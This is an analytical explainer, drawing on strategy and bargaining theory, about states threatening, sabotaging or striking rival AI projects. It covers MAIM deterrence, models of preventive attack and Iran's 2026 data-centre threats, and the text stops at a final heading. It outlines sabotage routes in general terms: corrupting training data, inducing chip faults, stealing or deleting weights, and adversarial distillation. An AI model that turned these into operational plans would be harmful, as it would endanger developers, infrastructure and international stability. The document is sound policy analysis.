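# Coercive Threats to Sabotage or Shut Down Rival AI Systems

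## What is a coercive threat against a rival's AI?

A coercive threat against a rival's AI is a demand backed by a penalty that would fall on the rival's AI systems or on something those systems need. One government might warn another that its hackers will disable the other's data centre unless engineers there stop training a particular model. A chip maker might threaten to end deliveries unless a customer meets its demands. Most discussion concerns the United States and China, but smaller states and private companies can also make such threats. Iran made several in 2026.

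A government might make such a threat because it fears what a rival's AI could become. Several American developers say openly that they want to build systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers what would follow if the United States built such systems well before anyone else, reports the claim that sole possession could bring a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to get one's way across all levers of power, indefinitely. The paper also gives reasons to doubt this, since the leading country would have to reduce the harm from a retaliatory attack to a bearable level, which would take a series of difficult technical achievements. A worried government may act before it knows whether the claim is right.

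### Coercion and brute force

Much of the vocabulary for such situations comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who distinguished brute force from coercion in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. An army that uses brute force takes or destroys what it wants, regardless of the enemy's wishes. A coercer needs the enemy to make a decision and uses the prospect of pain to influence it.

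A government that wants to keep its rival from having a certain AI model could use brute force, destroying with missiles the only building with enough chips to train it. It could instead use coercion, disabling the cooling in one hall and announcing that it will do the same to the others unless training ends. The damage might look much the same in both cases, so Schelling placed the difference as often in the intent as in the instrument.

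Unlike brute force, which succeeds when someone uses it, the power to hurt works best in reserve, because fear of further damage produces compliance. Biddle (2020), in *Coercion Theory*, an introduction for military officers, gives the example of a kidnapper who kills the hostage and has nothing left to trade. A government that has already destroyed its rival's one large data centre is in the same position. There must also be room for a bargain. Giving in has to be less harmful to the victim than the threatened action, and Schelling held that coercion cannot work between parties whose interests are completely opposed. A government that thinks its survival depends on finishing an AI model will put up with heavy damage before it stops. Biddle notes that determination usually matters more than raw power in deciding a contest of this kind.

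### "Do not start" and "stop"

Coercion comes in two forms. Deterrence aims to keep an actor from starting something. Compellence, a word Schelling coined, aims to make an actor do something, which includes stopping or undoing something it has already started.

In AI, the contrast is between "do not start this training run" and "stop it". A training run is the long computation, often lasting weeks or months, in which thousands of chips adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs well. A government that says "do not start" can make its preparations and wait, because it has to act only if the rival starts the run. To stop a run already under way, it has to move first. Schelling explains in *The Art of Commitment* that the coercer often has to begin the punishment and keep it up until the other side gives way, so it must choose a punishment it can bear for that long.

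A compellent threat also needs a deadline. It must give the rival enough time to comply but fall before the training run finishes, when the demand becomes worthless. The threatener must also decide how much to demand, because "stop" could mean pausing the run, deleting the model, letting inspectors in, or promising never to try again. Schelling thought the answer was obvious for discrete acts such as spy plane flights, where the demand is for none at all, but much less obvious for activities that are complex and hard to observe, such as support for insurgents. One named training run at a known site resembles the spy flights, while a general programme of research towards superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) is closer to support for insurgents.

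Even a plain prohibition can have unclear boundaries. Schelling described a child who is told not to go into the water. The child dips his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, without ever committing a clear offence. A developer facing a limit on computing power could similarly make each run slightly larger than the last.

Biddle cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who reviewed five empirical studies and concluded that compellence succeeds only about 35 percent of the time. That figure comes from older disputes between states, so it is at best a rough starting point for AI. It is still relevant because large AI programmes are already under way in several countries, and a threat against a programme in progress will usually be partly compellent.

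### Denial, punishment and assurance

Deterrence can work by denial, which means convincing the other side that its act will fail, or by punishment, which means convincing it that the act will bring it more harm than benefit. To deter an AI project, a government could threaten to corrupt every training run until the project collapses, which is denial, or it could threaten sanctions or strikes on unrelated assets, which is punishment.

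The owner of an AI project can use the same two methods to protect it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes a national strategy to deter theft, sabotage and coercion against American AI systems. The US government would use deterrence by punishment, committing itself to specific responses such as economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences. It would keep a detailed, largely classified policy for internal use and issue a shorter, vaguer statement for adversaries.

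Iran's threats in 2026 also count as punishment. IBTimes UK's *Iran Threatens OpenAI's Stargate AI Data Centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) describes a video of 3 April in which a military spokesman threatened regional infrastructure with American shareholders if the United States went ahead with strikes on Iranian power plants. The video singled out Stargate UAE, a huge computing site under construction with OpenAI among its backers. Cook's *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (2026) reports that on 30 November Mohsen Rezaei of Iran's Supreme National Security Council extended the threat to American-linked data centres across the region if the White House ordered new strikes. Iranian retaliation had already hit facilities in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates during the fighting earlier in the year, which gave the warning some credibility.

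Iran was trying to prevent a war, and slowing American AI was not its stated aim. The data centres were valuable targets within range. Tehran may also have wanted Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Doha to talk Washington out of an attack, a view that *伊朗警告：再开战将重击美国经济命脉* (文远, 2026), in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, attributes to Andreas Krieg, a security scholar at King's College London. The Emirati response points towards denial, which means reducing what an attacker could gain from any one strike. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that the country is replacing a single ten-square-mile campus with a scattered network of smaller, hardened sites.

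Neither method works without assurance, the credible promise that an actor who complies will escape the harm. Schelling's example is the sentry who says "One more step and I shoot". The threat deters the intruder only if he believes he will be safe if he stops. A deterrer shows this every day by not carrying out the threat. Assurance is harder for a compeller to give, because the victim has to give something up first and then trust that no second demand will follow. A government that halts its training run under threat must wonder whether the next demand will be for its chips, and whether the threatener will use the pause to finish its own model. *Demonstrating Restraint* uses "trampling" to describe what foreign governments may fear most, that a country with such a lead would use it to undermine their survival.

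A threat with weak assurance can be worse than no threat. Schelling observed that an enemy who expects an attack whatever he does has more reason to strike, and to do so sooner. By the same logic, developers who expect sabotage whatever they do have more reason to hurry and to hide their work.

### Preventive and preemptive attack

RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, distinguishes preemptive attacks from preventive ones, though people often use "preemptive" for any attack that comes first. A state attacks preemptively when it believes the enemy is about to attack and it would rather strike first than second. RAND's standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. A state attacks preventively when it would rather fight sooner than later, usually because it expects the balance of strength to move against it, as in the classic case of Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's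 Osirak nuclear facility. International law accepts truly preemptive attacks as self-defence but usually does not accept preventive ones.

Disabling a rival's servers to stop an imminent cyberattack would be preemptive, while disabling them because the model in training might give the rival an overwhelming advantage in two years would be preventive. The scenarios that worry AI strategists are mostly preventive. They involve an expected shift in power, which theorists of war treat as a bargain that fails because the rising side cannot commit to how it will act once it is stronger. According to RAND, striking first is more attractive when the enemy's attack is more certain and when the side striking first would gain more by moving early. Both are hard to judge when the AI model is unfinished.

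### What there is to attack

A frontier AI project, one that tries to build the most capable models of its day, has many parts that an adversary can reach in different ways.

Frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, according to Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), and very few companies can make them. A supplier can refuse to sell the chips, and a saboteur can interfere with the factories. The data centres that house the chips are large, fixed and hard to hide. They need enormous amounts of electricity and constant cooling, so an attacker can stop the computers by attacking only the power plant or the cooling system. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares data centres that serve military AI to the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists. It also describes a quieter method, propaganda that stirs up existing local anger at data centres and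 at the power and water projects they depend on.

All this machinery produces model weights, which are files of numbers that hold what the model has learned. A spy can steal the weights by copying them, and an intruder can corrupt or delete them. Copying leaves the owner with a working model, so it does not stop a project in the way that corruption might. Intruders can tamper with training data and software in similar ways. A foreign service can also spy on, recruit or blackmail staff. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, claim that at most companies a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on the project. Many developers rent computing power from cloud companies, and many users of AI rent access to someone else's model, so both groups can lose access to what they rent.

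### Four forms of threat

Hendrycks and colleagues propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a condition in which the prospect of sabotage deters any bid for AI dominance. Their proposal includes a ladder of escalating hostile acts against an AI project, with espionage at the bottom, three ways of damaging the project itself in the middle, and broader hostilities at the top.

Covert sabotage means secret damage, for instance by an insider who alters training data or a hacker who makes chips fail more often. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares it to Stuxnet, the computer worm that secretly damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment programme. An open cyberattack visibly disrupts the project, perhaps by shutting down its cooling or a nearby power plant. A kinetic attack physically destroys the site, for example with missiles or drones.

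A supplier has a fourth option, the shut-off, which means withholding the chips, cloud services, software or model access that a rival depends on. Schelling admired an American use of this technique in June 1945, when French troops occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied plans and announced that they would treat any attempt to move them as a hostile act. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew. The French depended completely on those supplies, and the threat worked. Schelling compared the method to a landlord turning off a tenant's water and electricity instead of throwing the tenant out. It hurts nobody on the first day, and no single moment demands a violent reply.

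In typical cases the four compare as follows.

| Form | Visibility | Reversibility | Who can carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | Low; the victim may take it for an ordinary fault | Partial; engineers can restore clean copies, but lost training time is gone | Intelligence services, and insiders who work for them |
| Open cyberattack | High, though the culprit may deny it | Often good, unless it ruins equipment or deletes the only copies | States with strong cyber forces, perhaps some skilled private groups |
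| Kinetic attack | Very high | Poor; the owner has to rebuild | States, and some armed groups, with missiles or drones in range |
| Shut-off | High, at least to the customer | Good, if the supplier resumes | Only suppliers and the governments with authority over them |

Reversibility and visibility both matter for coercion. Schelling argued that a compellent action must be one the coercer can stop or reverse once the victim complies, because otherwise the victim has no reason to comply. A shut-off easily meets that condition, but a missile strike meets it only in that the coercer can hold back further missiles. Covert sabotage is easy to hide because, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, the unpredictability of training runs gives an attacker cover. But if engineers blame a bad result on a software bug, they will not know that a rival is demanding anything. Secret sabotage is therefore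 closer to brute force, unless the saboteur lets the rival know what it can do.

Fewer of these forms may be available as security improves. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that major projects could use large numbers of AIs to find and fix flaws in their own software, until covert sabotage and cyberattacks stop working. Governments could then threaten only missile strikes, a situation the paper calls dangerously unstable.

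### Threats, attacks and export controls

A threat can succeed without any attack. Barnett and Scher describe a scenario called "Threat of Sabotage", in which AI advances slowly because each country expects the others to interfere. Some sabotage might take place, but the expectation alone could be enough to slow progress. In their view, security at the leading projects would have to fall within a narrow range, strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough for rival states to monitor and damage the projects. Rezaei's warning illustrates the difference between a threat and an attack. He gave no details of specific sites and did not say that anyone had ordered a strike, according to IBTimes UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'*. An attack can also take place without a threat, as when a saboteur wrecks a training run and makes no demands.

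Export controls, the rules that limit what companies may sell abroad, are harder to classify because they can look exactly like a shut-off. The difference is their purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues want controls on AI chips partly to keep them from terrorist groups and small pariah states, which they treat as nonproliferation rather than deterrence. Deterrence tries to change what a rival intends to do, while these controls limit what a buyer is able to do and would not be lifted if a terrorist group promised to behave well. The same control becomes coercive when a government offers to relax it in exchange for something, such as a halt to a particular project. The targeted country may not find this distinction convincing, because it loses the chips either way and has to guess whether any concession would bring them back.

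## Why would a change in relative capability invite an attack?

A government that sees a rival pulling ahead in AI can negotiate or try to catch up. Attacking is usually more expensive than either, so a decision to attack needs explaining. The bargaining theory of war offers an explanation by treating armed conflict as a failed negotiation. Political scientists developed the theory for states that quarrel over territory, and parts of it need changing to fit the sabotage of a data centre.

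### Why fighting is wasteful

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asks why states that know war is costly do not settle beforehand. Fearon imagines two players dividing $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each player (half of $100, minus $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

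Almost any dispute has a peaceful settlement that both sides prefer to war. If state A would win a war with probability p, and the two sides would suffer losses of a and b from fighting, then both prefer peace whenever A's share of the stakes lies between p − a and p + b. That range exists as long as fighting causes some loss. Fearon measures these losses relative to the value of winning, so a government that thinks the first country to build superintelligence will control everything afterwards would treat even heavy war damage as a small loss.

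Several common explanations of war are incomplete. A state may well judge that victory is worth the losses of fighting, but it could have avoided those losses by dividing the stakes with its opponent. A rival's growing strength is not a sufficient explanation either, because the rival has good reason to offer concessions to avoid being attacked while it is still weak.

Fearon found two main reasons rational states could still fail to reach a deal. One is private information that a state has reason to hide or distort. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russian view, because Russia had no reason to believe mere announcements and explaining the war plan would have made it less likely to work. An AI developer with a secret advance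 could have the same difficulty, because proving what its model can do might help rivals copy or counter it.

The other is the commitment problem, in which a rising actor cannot make a binding promise not to use its future strength. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that scholars had paid this problem too little attention. As Britain learned more about Hitler's aims in 1939, it became surer that it would rather fight than satisfy them. If ignorance were the only cause of war, learning more would have made Britain more peaceful.

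### How a shift in power defeats a deal

A rising state would like to offer its stronger rival concessions in exchange for being left alone. If the rival could gain a great deal by attacking now, one year's concessions may not be enough, and the rising state has to promise more in later years. By then it will be strong enough to break that promise, and no court or world government can enforce it. The rival can foresee this, so it may attack while it still has the advantage.

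Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but control of the Gulf's oil would have given it a great deal of bargaining power over a country that relied on that oil. A government worried about a rival's AI could reason the same way. Even if it never expected an attack, it might expect to make concessions on trade, technology and disputed territory for as long as the rival stayed ahead.

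History gives the argument some support, though less than its logic might suggest. Fearon quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious about 1914. In his reading, German leaders were readier to risk a war because they feared the growth of Russian power, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Fearon concludes that preventive motives probably make war more likely in combination with other causes.

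### A condition for attack

A simplified version of Powell's argument shows how large the shift has to be. Suppose a falling actor and a rising actor share benefits worth 1 each year. The riser would win a war fought this year with probability p, and one fought in any later year with probability p′. The winner keeps all the benefits permanently.

The calculation needs three more quantities. W, the weight of the future, is the value today of receiving 1 in every later year. If an actor values each year at a fraction δ of the year before, then W = δ/(1 − δ), so a δ of 0.9 gives W = 9. The faller's cost of fighting now is c, and the riser's cost of fighting later, expressed per year, is k.

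If the faller attacks now, it wins with probability 1 − p, and victory is worth 1 + W. Its expected gain is

(1 − p)(1 + W) − c.

If it waits, the riser can give it at most the whole of this year's benefits, which is 1. From next year the riser could fight and expect p′ − k a year, so no one will believe a promise to accept less than that. The faller can count on no more than the remainder, 1 − p′ + k a year, which makes waiting worth at most

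1 + W(1 − p′ + k).

The faller attacks when the first expression is larger than the second. After cancelling the terms that appear on both sides, the condition is

W(p′ − p) > p + c + Wk.

The left side is what the faller loses over all later years from the shift in power. The right side is what it gains by keeping the peace: the riser's share of this year's benefits (p), the losses it avoids by not fighting now (c), and whatever it can keep because the riser would concede it each year to avoid a later war (Wk).

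To illustrate with invented numbers, let W = 9, p = 0.5, c = 0.5 and k = 0.05. The right side is then 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.45 = 1.45. If the riser's chance of winning is about to jump to p′ = 0.9, the left side is 9 × 0.4 = 3.6, and the faller attacks. If it will rise only to 0.6, the left side is 0.9, and the faller does not attack. The threshold for attacking is a p′ of about 0.66. Whether AI could shift the odds of a conflict that far is uncertain.

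The attack at 0.9 is wasteful even for the attacker. War gives the faller an expected total of 4.5 (half of 10, minus 0.5), while a permanent 47.5 percent share of the benefits would give it 4.75. The riser would also prefer that deal, since it would get 5.25, compared with at most 5 from a war now. But from next year the riser could get 0.85 a year by fighting, and the deal gives it only 0.525, so both sides know that the riser would break the agreement.

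The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the rise from 0.5 to 0.9 took eight years, in steps of 0.05, the left side would be only 0.45 at each step and the faller could accept a new deal every year. Slow progress in AI could therefore take a rival just as far as a sudden breakthrough without ever giving the faller a good moment to attack. Concern for the future also makes war more likely. A government that values each year at only two thirds of the year before has W = 2, so even the jump to 0.9 produces 0.8 on the left against 1.1 on the right, and the government lets the rival rise.

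The condition also makes peace fairly easy to sustain, because it assumes that the riser will later settle for the least it could get by fighting. In Fearon's version, the riser makes the demands and takes as much as the faller will accept. With the same numbers, the faller then attacks once p′ exceeds about 0.56, so the rise to 0.6 now leads to war. Two governments with identical forecasts of a rival's strength might make opposite choices because one expects the rival to bargain harder.

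### Concessions that add to power

In the calculation above, power shifts on its own, but a deal can also shift it when the thing in dispute is a source of strength. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few tiny islands that he seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. According to Fearon, a main reason was that the Finns did not trust him not to use the islands to press for more.

Powell discusses a later model of Fearon's in which states never fight as long as small concessions cause only small changes in power. Bargaining can break down when one concession causes a sudden jump in power, as when a state gives up a mountain pass. Advanced chips and model weights are also sources of strength. Governments can trade chips in small batches and stop if the other side cheats, but model weights are more like the mountain pass, because whoever receives a working copy has the whole model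 at once.

Powell describes another reason to attack, which does not depend on a shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a war might end that expense. In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of permanent readiness might drive the United States to war or into "some form of dictatorial government". A country that had to guard all its networks against a rival's AI indefinitely could face a similar choice, although an attack would end the expense only if the rival could not rebuild.

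### When an attack only buys time

In the argument so far, the winner of a war keeps everything permanently. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), writing in the *American Journal of Political Science*, objected that existing accounts of the commitment problem did not explain how fighting solves it. If the loser survives, it can start to rise again. The objection is stronger for sabotage than for war, since a developer that loses a data centre still has its engineers and most of their knowledge.

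A more modest calculation fits this case better. Suppose that sabotage succeeds with probability q and delays the shift in power by T years. Each year of delay saves the attacker L, and the operation costs K, including any retaliation. It pays when

qTL > K.

Let q = 0.5, L = 0.4 and K = 0.5, which are again invented numbers. L matches the earlier example, where the riser's chance of winning rose by 0.4 and its share of the benefits would rise by about as much. A delay of two years is worth 0.5 × 2 × 0.4 = 0.4, which is less than the operation's cost of 0.5. A delay of five years is worth 1.0, so the sabotage is worthwhile. The break-even delay is two and a half years.

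A low-cost operation can be worthwhile even if it delays the rival only briefly. If an intelligence service could secretly corrupt a training run at a cost of 0.1, it would break even with a delay of only six months. A missile strike has a higher cost, so it makes sense only if it sets the rival back for years. The service might repeat its sabotage the following year, and such operations could become routine. Repetition has limits, though, because the victim learns about its own weaknesses from each attempt. If better security cut the chance of success to 0.2, an operation with a cost of 0.5 would not be worthwhile even with a five-year delay.

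The formula gives a year of delay in the distant future the same weight as one next year, which somewhat overstates the value of long delays. It also assumes the rival's plans are fixed, but a developer that learns of the sabotage might spend more and work faster, making the true delay shorter than the physical damage suggests. The original puzzle remains, because a rival that expected sabotage could offer to slow down voluntarily and spare both sides the harm of an attack. The attacker would have to believe the offer and have some way to check that the work had really slowed.

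### Uncertainty about the rival's progress

Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large, fast shifts in power come from military investments that a state chooses to make. Earlier models had concentrated on economic growth, which no rival can easily prevent. The difference matters because a state can be deterred from investing. If its rival can observe the investment decision perfectly, they find that peace prevails, because the state knows that investing would bring a preventive attack and so does not invest. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on similar deterrence.

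The result changes if a state can hide its investment, because it may be tempted to finish the new weapon and present it as an accomplished fact. Its rival, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists. The political scientist David Lake, replying on the blog Duck of Minerva, saw the lag between the investment and its military effect as the argument's key innovation, since the lag gives the rival a window for attack. A long AI training run creates such a window.

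The earlier numbers give an idea of how much evidence an attacker would need. Suppose the faller suspects a secret project that would raise the riser's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.9 if it succeeded, and would change nothing otherwise. The faller goes to war once it thinks there is more than about a 40 percent chance that the project exists and will succeed. It would turn to sabotage at just over 10 percent, if the sabotage costs 0.1, has the same even chance of working, and would delay a real project by five years. Low-cost attacks would therefore often hit projects that were never a threat.

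The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 is a useful illustration of Debs and Monteiro's theory but weak evidence for it, because the war's causes are disputed. They regard the invasion as a rational response to uncertainty about Iraqi weapons. Spaniel replied on Duck of Minerva that imperfect information cannot explain the war if each country is treated as a single actor, because Saddam Hussein took credible steps to reopen negotiations just before the fighting began. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) finds scholars still divided over whether the main motive was fear of Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists or a desire to preserve American dominance.

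Other kinds of uncertainty can favour peace. Most models assume that states know in advance how far power will shift. *Peaceful Uncertainty* has states estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities, and finds that the standard models predict too much war. This seems relevant to AI, where the size of any military advantage is still largely a forecast. A government may also be unsure whether a rising country's aims conflict with its own. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that responds to this doubt with limited containment, meaning pressure short of war. Containment makes it less rewarding for a hostile riser to pretend to be friendly, so friendly behaviour becomes better evidence of friendly aims. Preventive war is rational in that model only when the declining state knows that the riser's goals are incompatible with its own.

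### The fear of being struck first

Fearon illustrates the logic of preemptive attacks with two gunslingers. Both would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most prefer to shoot the other in the back. Neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone, because there is no sheriff to enforce it and a man who has been shot cannot punish the other for breaking it.

Fearon's condition is that peace cannot hold if striking first, rather than being struck first, raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. Suppose a state would win with probability 0.7 if it attacked first and 0.4 if it waited to be attacked, and a war would cost each side 0.1. The advantage of 0.3 exceeds the combined cost of 0.2, so at least one side would prefer to attack however the stakes were divided. If war cost each side 0.2, peace could hold.

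Powell sees first-strike advantage as another commitment problem caused by shifting power. A state that keeps negotiating gives its rival a chance to strike first, which temporarily makes the rival stronger. If both states are very patient and war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, his threshold is a change of 0.25 in the chance of winning. This threshold applies whether the change comes from a rival's growth or from letting the rival strike first. AI could increase the first-strike advantage if, for example, a country ran its cyber defences from the same data centres that trained its best models. A successful first strike on those centres would then take away much of its ability to respond.

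In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Schelling considered two players who each give the other some reason for suspicion, though the initial danger is small. One might attack only because it fears an attack. The other knows this and becomes more afraid, which gives the first player more to fear in turn. Schelling asked whether fear could multiply this way between players who calculate rationally and understand their situation, or whether it requires panic or error.

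This explanation is disputed. Fearon notes that Powell had argued that rational adversaries would not fall into this spiral. Fearon doubts that two states would often fail to coordinate if both preferred peace and could talk to each other. Even in July 1914, he observes, European leaders with extreme ideas about the value of striking first did not reason that someone was bound to attack whatever diplomats agreed. He thinks first-strike advantages mainly make other disputes more dangerous, by reducing the number of deals that both sides would keep. For AI, this suggests concentrating on crises in which two governments already suspect each other of preparing an attack and have little time to check.

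### Politics, error and third parties

All these calculations assume that each side is a single actor that weighs gains and losses correctly. But a government may gain from a conflict that harms its country. Powell models a ruling faction that has to share the nation's wealth with its domestic rivals. If victory would improve its chances of staying in power, the faction may choose to fight even though the country would do better by settling. Similarly, a leader could order an attack on a foreign data centre because it would be popular at home, whatever its effect on the rival's AI. Domestic politics can also discourage an attack, if voters would punish a leader for starting a war over a threat they cannot see.

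Leaders also misjudge their opponents. Analysts with the same information can reach different conclusions because the subject is too complex for them, and Fearon suspects that this may matter more in practice than secret information about military strength. He knew of no clear case in which leaders became less confident of winning a war because an opponent stood firm. Such errors seem especially likely with AI, because officials would have to estimate what an unfinished model will be able to do and how much that would matter in a conflict that may be years away.

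Even an accurate model would not predict particular attacks well. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why only one of two similar disputes becomes a war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. An inequality such as W(p′ − p) > p + c + Wk can show what makes an attack more tempting, but it cannot reliably predict whether one will happen.

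The calculations also include only two players. According to *Domestic uncertainty, third-party resolve, and international conflict* (2018), leaders in a crisis also consider how other countries will respond, and they are more likely to fight when they form inconsistent estimates of their rivals' strength and determination. An attack on an AI project could involve many outsiders. The data centre might be in an allied country, its chips might come from another, and its owner might be a company with customers around the world. The harm these outsiders could do to the attacker in response might prevent the attack. An ally's promise of protection could also encourage the riser to press ahead with a project it would otherwise have slowed.

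## Who has more reason to attack, the leader or the follower?

Preventive attacks come from states that expect to lose ground, which in AI could be the follower if the leader is pulling away or the leader if the follower is catching up. Which side has more reason to attack therefore depends largely on how large the gap is, whether it is growing or shrinking, and how much each government thinks it matters.

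### The size of the gap

The United States leads China by months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many test results into a single capabilities index, finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. It also finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been an average of four months behind closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. That gap is 8 points on its index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Chinese companies make some of the strongest open models, but the two averages cover different periods and different groups of models, so they do not show that China has caught up by three months.

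Test scores make the race look closer. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts the best American and Chinese models only 2.7 percent apart, according to Caixin Global (2026). The United States leads in the number of models (50 to 30) and in private investment, while China leads in research publications and robots. The lag could still be several months, because months of work may add only a few points on a test where both countries' models already do well.

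Estimates of the gap in months also depend on how the analyst measures it. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that companies release models at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. Suppose American models scored 140 in January and 150 in July, and a Chinese model scored 146 in October. The gap is nine months if measured from the weaker American model and three months if measured from the stronger one. A straight line between the two American scores gives about five and a half months, and scaling01 prefers a smoothed estimate of this kind.

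These figures leave out models that companies have built but not released, which a worried government would most want to know about. They also leave out most of what turns a good model into national strength. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) lists manufacturing, energy, engineering talent, minerals, alliances and logistics among the factors that talk of an AI race tends to ignore. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, objects to relative measures altogether. He argues that advanced Chinese models threaten American security whatever the size of the American lead (report summarised in CNAS's *Sharper*, 2026).

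### The follower's case

If a follower believes the leader is about to finish a system that would leave everyone else permanently weaker, the commitment problem gives it a reason to attack before then. Hendrycks and colleagues base their proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction on this fear. In a passage that *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes, they predict that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". They add that a rival's survival is in danger even if the leader loses control of its AI, so even a leader with peaceful aims could frighten the follower.

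A follower seven months behind has to delay the leader by only seven months to draw level. If the delay is longer, the follower moves ahead, and the former leader then has a limited time to attack too. A successful attack might therefore swap the two countries' roles without ending the danger of attack.

The follower can copy the leader's models instead of sabotaging them. Remler and Ben Hayum, whose work CNAS summarises, describe "adversarial distillation", in which Chinese developers gain unauthorised access to American models and use them to improve their own. A follower that learns from the leader's models would lose a source of progress by disabling them. Better security at American companies might therefore make sabotage more attractive, because Chinese developers who could no longer copy the models would lose less by disabling them.

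### The leader's case

The leader has a lead to protect and may also have better tools for attacking rivals. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* identifies cyber conflict as the field in which AGI could most plausibly outperform people by a wide margin, because it might find and exploit software weaknesses far more effectively. A country with the best AI could then sabotage others at lower cost and with less chance of getting caught.

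A leader can also fear a surprise. China might reach AGI through an unexpected breakthrough, perhaps in robotics, and overturn an American lead that had looked safe. A leader that knows it has poor information about rival projects may worry about this even while it leads on every published test.

But the leader also has more to lose in an exchange of attacks. Invented figures can illustrate how the two considerations compare. Suppose either side can try to delay the other's project by a year. Each attempt lowers the attacker's payoff by 0.1, and a successful one lowers the victim's payoff by 0.4 and raises the attacker's by the same amount. The leader's attempts succeed with probability 0.6 and the follower's with probability 0.3, and the victim always retaliates once.

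If the leader attacks, it can expect to gain 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and lose 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.22, so the attack is just worthwhile. If the follower attacks, it can expect to gain 0.12 and lose 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.34. For an attack to be worthwhile, the follower would have to value a year's delay to the leader at more than about 1.13, nearly three times the 0.4 used here, which might happen if it thought its survival was at stake. The leader's margin is very thin. If it relied so heavily on AI that losing a year cost it 0.5, its expected loss would rise to 0.25 and it would do better not to attack.

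The follower is thus likely to attack only if it is very afraid, while the leader might attack simply because it expects to lose little by doing so. Both could also feel at the same time that they were losing ground. American officials might expect China to catch up while Chinese officials expected the United States to pull away, and at least one of those forecasts would be wrong.

### A close race or a wide gap

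In a close race, even minor sabotage can change who finishes first. Disrupting the leader's work for six months would reverse a four-month lead, but a follower that was 14 months behind would still trail by eight months. That follower would need to do lasting damage to get ahead.

A close race is dangerous only if governments think a lead of a few months matters. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) attributes the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. If governments expected the second state to catch up before the first could do much with its lead, a close race would be fairly safe. A wide gap would give the leader time to work carefully, but it would also give the follower more to fear. Bauschard asks how China would react if the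 United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants it to have.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race for superintelligence are reasons not to race. These assumptions are that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and understand this. If both are true, the rival understands it too and has a strong reason to stop the leader by force. The race also makes it more likely that the winner loses control of its AI, or that concentrated power destroys the democracy the race was meant to protect. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would race whatever the other did. Their conclusion that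 cooperation is possible depends on this preference for mutual restraint, which a government that wanted dominance for its own sake would not have.

### States with weak AI programmes

A third state may have less reason to hold back than either of the two main competitors. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the case for sabotage applies to any pair of rivals, and suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack because it cannot compete in AI. Unlike China, which can hope to win the race or at least stay close, Russia can only hope that nobody wins it soon. A state with no important AI projects also has little to lose from retaliation in kind, so the leader would have to threaten something else that state values.

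Iran has shown that a country far from the AI frontier can hit the infrastructure of leading countries. Three days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran in 2026, its Revolutionary Guards launched drones at Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The Intercept (2026) calls this the first deliberate attack on private-sector data centres in military history. Iran was retaliating in a war already under way, so the strikes show what a weak AI power can do but are little evidence of whether one would start a conflict to slow the leader down. Many third states also rent American or Chinese AI and would harm themselves by disrupting it.

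### Would a lead be decisive?

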